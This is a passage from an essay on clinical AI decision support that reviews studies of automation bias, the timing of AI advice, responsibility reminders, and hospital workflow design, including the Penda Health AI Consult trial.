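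Patients and jurors may prefer that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, whether or not this improves the decision. In one of two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making her own assessment. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI. A hospital could gain this goodwill even if its doctors put little thought into their first opinions.

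### Checking the clinician's plan in ordinary clinics

The largest test of a similar workflow took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, write their notes as usual. When they leave a section of the record, a tool called AI Consult reviews what they have written. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice they can choose to open, and red for a serious problem. They must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to follow it.

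Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the developers first ran it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The check works best after the clinician has formed a view but before she has told the patient.

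In that study, run by Penda and OpenAI, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the AI group's patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant before or after adjustment.

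Clinicians in the trial were free to disagree with the AI. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they never wrote down. Even so, these figures suggest that leaving the decision to clinicians does not ensure that they decide well.

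In the earlier study, clinicians who had the tool showed some sign of learning, as the share of their visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. They may have been making better decisions before the software checked them, which is what a design like this should achieve. But missing vital signs also triggered red alerts, so part of the improvement could be more complete notes, which are better practice but don't necessarily reflect better reasoning about the patient.

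### Telling clinicians who is responsible

A hospital could remind clinicians that the decision is theirs instead of changing the order of work. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several ways of doing this in an online experiment with licensed hospital physicians in China. They randomly assigned 105 people to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

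Each physician read a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, except in the control group, which received no such intervention. The physicians then diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they followed the same steps:

1. They made a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it.
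2. They saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2 and said whether they agreed.
3. If the two diagnoses matched, they moved on to the next case.
4. If not, they chose whether to revise their diagnosis, then rated their confidence again.

Physicians in Liu and Wu's "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers also measured calibration, the gap between how confident physicians were and how often they were right, where a smaller gap is better. A physician who is 80% confident on average but right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.20.

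| Responsibility condition | Correct final diagnoses, out of 240 | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 (59.2%) | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 143 (59.6%) | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 119 (49.6%) | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 172 (71.7%) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible produced one more correct answer than telling them nothing. The statement may have changed little because they probably assumed it already, and nobody could sue them over an invented patient. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of ten. It fits earlier research in which making users more accountable did little to reduce automation bias.

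Sharing responsibility equally with the AI clearly worsened calibration. The fall in accuracy was large but not quite statistically significant. Liu and Wu suggest the cause may be responsibility diffusion, in which physicians who share responsibility leave some of the thinking to the AI. They acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible anyone felt, so this remains a guess.

The group that received reminders at disagreement gave 30 more correct answers than the control group, a gain of 12.5 percentage points, plausibly between four and 21. A reminder at that moment reaches the physician while she can still change her answer, whereas a general statement comes before she has an answer to reconsider. But this group also agreed with the AI more often and changed more answers than the control group, so some of the gain may have come from following good advice rather than from checking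 more independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because the equal-sharing group also agreed more often and changed more answers, yet had the fewest correct answers.

The physicians who received these reminders were the most accurate group, and they also claimed less credit for the diagnoses than the control group did. They may have felt less like sole authors, or they may have been honest about the help they received.

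All four groups made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helps. But the reminders depend on that step, because software can't detect a disagreement unless the physician has recorded a view. The reminders also don't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because the physician then goes straight to the next case with the mistake apparently confirmed.

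### Two diagnoses, or none

Fregosi and colleagues propose "judicial" designs to prevent that kind of easy agreement. In one, a single system presents two competing diagnoses with an argument for each. In the other, two separate systems each generate an argument for a different diagnosis. The arguments are persuasive but may be wrong. The clinician has to judge between them, so she can't finish the case just by accepting the software's output.

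The study still seems to have no published results. It measures felt agency with a 22-item scale, but every participant works through five cases with a single recommendation and then five with competing diagnoses, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference in scores between the two sets.

An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that showing clinicians several possible diagnoses keeps them judging for themselves. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. One format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. When the top diagnosis on that list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases. They followed a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation in 25% to 31% of cases.

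The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. The formats were not wrong about exactly the same cases, which could explain some of the gap. The list was also ranked, so a busy radiologist could take the first item. Two advocates arguing on equal terms might make her think harder, but if the patient has a disease that neither argues for, they could also keep her from considering it.

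A more radical design offers no diagnosis. Researchers at the Milan laboratory where Fregosi works asked 16 orthopaedic doctors to look for fractures in 18 spine X-rays. After each answer, the software showed the doctor three similar X-rays from past patients with known diagnoses, two that supported the answer and one that didn't. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 for the better and five for the worse. This small benefit could be due to chance, but the doctors still had to interpret the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

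### Prompts that force a second thought

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the user think before continuing. Before the night doctor signs, her screen might prompt her to name one reason not to give this patient the fluid. She would have to recall the heart failure, or at least look it up in the chart.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a gentler nudge on 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. The set-up resembled the Pakistani trial of wrong advice from ChatGPT, except that all the physicians received six recommendations, three of them flawed. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each case. Three other language models from different families supplied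 the ratings.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. A warning light showed them where to look, but they still had to find the mistake, which left some of the judgment to them. They also relied on other AI systems to signal when to judge. If all the models shared an error, the light would wrongly reassure them. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so it isn't clear whether both are necessary.

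Reflection may come more naturally when it is part of a familiar task. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians thought aloud while they worked on complex cases. Without guidance, they mostly used a chatbot to look things up or confirm what they thought, often scanning its answer for a single supporting detail. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the AI as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. To write such a note, a doctor has to choose the relevant facts and decide what to ask, which is much of the work that drafting software takes away. The study did not measure whether deeper engagement led to better decisions.

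### Explanations can make advice harder to refuse

An explanation should let a clinician check the advice instead of trusting it. But it can also just make the advice more convincing, as supportive-looking citations did in Chanda's experiment. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies with similar results. In one, systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the other, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

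The best result for explanations came when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step, another format in Spitzer's experiment. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the AI was wrong.

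Their own figures only weakly support that. Radiologists followed wrong advice in about 30% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning, no less often than without it. They followed correct advice more often when it came with reasoning, but the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but it was no longer significant when they considered only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong.

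The radiologists also accepted the AI's correct diagnoses about as often when its reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). If the reasoning had persuaded them, the mistakes should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. They may have had good reasons of their own, or they may have found the diagnosis plausible and skimmed the reasoning. The difference matters a great deal for authorship, and a study could test it by asking radiologists to explain their diagnoses before showing them which parts of the AI's reasoning were wrong.

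### What a hospital can change

Everett, Spitzer, and Liu and Wu changed what clinicians saw on a screen, but not how employers responded to clinicians' choices. Hospitals have at least four other options, and these experiments provide only indirect evidence about them.

A hospital can let clinicians override an alert without penalty. Penda comes close to this, since its clinicians must read a red alert but need not obey it. They rejected the advice entirely in almost a quarter of the alerts that the panel reviewed, so they evidently felt able to disagree, unlike the nurse Melissa Beebe, who drew blood because she believed she had to. But the trial had no group working under a stricter rule, so it can't show that this freedom improved care. Hospitals would also need to keep investigating overrides that harm patients, because a no-penalty rule would otherwise protect careless clinicians.

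If doctors had to record their reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, they would have one less incentive to agree. The night doctor must currently explain why she unticked the fluid, but she can sign the whole order set without giving a reason. Asking for a reason every time would double the paperwork, so a hospital could ask at random, perhaps for one acceptance in 20. Doctors would then always need to have a reason but would seldom have to write it down. They would have to write it themselves, because a record that the same software can fill in doesn't show what the doctor thought.

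Protected practice without AI is meant to maintain clinicians' skills. The fall in adenoma detection in Poland suggests why doctors might need this practice, but also why it could be risky, because patients examined without the software could lose its benefit. It would be safer for doctors to practice on past cases, or to finish their own search and then switch the AI on before the patient leaves.

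Colleagues can review decisions that follow the AI as well as those that depart from it. The panel in Kenya did this for research. A department that looked only at rejected alerts would miss every case where a clinician accepted bad advice. Reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's, or they may accept the same bad advice. Such reviews could also help the isolated general practitioners in the German interviews, who had been using a chatbot in place of a colleague.

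### Time, fatigue and good advice refused

Having clinicians record their own view before seeing the AI's can add little time. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians went first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant. At 20 patients a day, that would be about half an hour. In the Kenyan trial, however, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. Clinicians there had to write their findings and plan anyway, so recording a first view added no new step.

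Prompts become less effective when clinicians see too many of them. In testing, Penda found that clinicians might start ignoring alerts if the threshold for triggering them was too low, and it loosened its standard for what counted as an incomplete history. At one stage, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check, causing a cycle of pop-ups until the engineers fixed it. Liu and Wu warn that the effect of their reminders could fade, since the physicians in their study saw them over ten cases at most. In the invented hospital, the night doctor disagrees with 20 of 25 alerts in a shift, so she would see the reminder 20 times and might soon dismiss it without reading it.

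A prompt to reconsider can also lead a clinician to the wrong answer. In Chanda's experiment, when the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right, it was usually the model. A message such as "remember that this is your decision" would do harm if it made physicians more attached to their first answers. A better prompt would have them re-examine the evidence, for example by asking which finding would settle the question. In the second-opinion group of Everett's trial, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's view and fell in 12, so discouraging revision would have prevented more improvements than declines.

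### Judgement or only the feeling of it

A design restores clinicians' judgement if their own assessments can change what happens to the patient. If the software still determines the result, a design that makes clinicians more confident, or more satisfied with their part in the decision, restores only the feeling of judging for themselves. Several studies found that this feeling and clinicians' actual influence on decisions changed separately.

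The Milan laboratory tested another tool, which was meant to make orthopaedic doctors doubt the AI. Along with its diagnosis, the software showed two similar past cases, one it had got right and one it had got wrong. Accuracy did not improve and may have slipped slightly. The more experienced doctors found the tool more useful than the others did, although several of them had abandoned correct answers after seeing its output. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were somewhat more confident when an AI system supported them before they decided. Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right, but their accuracy was 62.5% when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

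Physicians' satisfaction also gives no reason to prefer one order over the other. In each of Everett's two groups, at least 95% of physicians said the AI was a valuable collaborator, and nearly all said it made them more confident in their diagnoses.

Requiring clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice has the strongest claim to restore judgement, because they must at least produce an answer of their own. But a tired doctor who knows that a more accurate answer will appear as soon as she types something may type whatever comes to mind, and the record will still show that she decided first. In Liu and Wu's experiment, first answers were about equally accurate in all four groups, but the experiment covered only ten cases. A hospital that adopted this design could check whether first answers were getting worse over time, and could occasionally withhold the AI's answer altogether so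 that clinicians could not count on seeing it.
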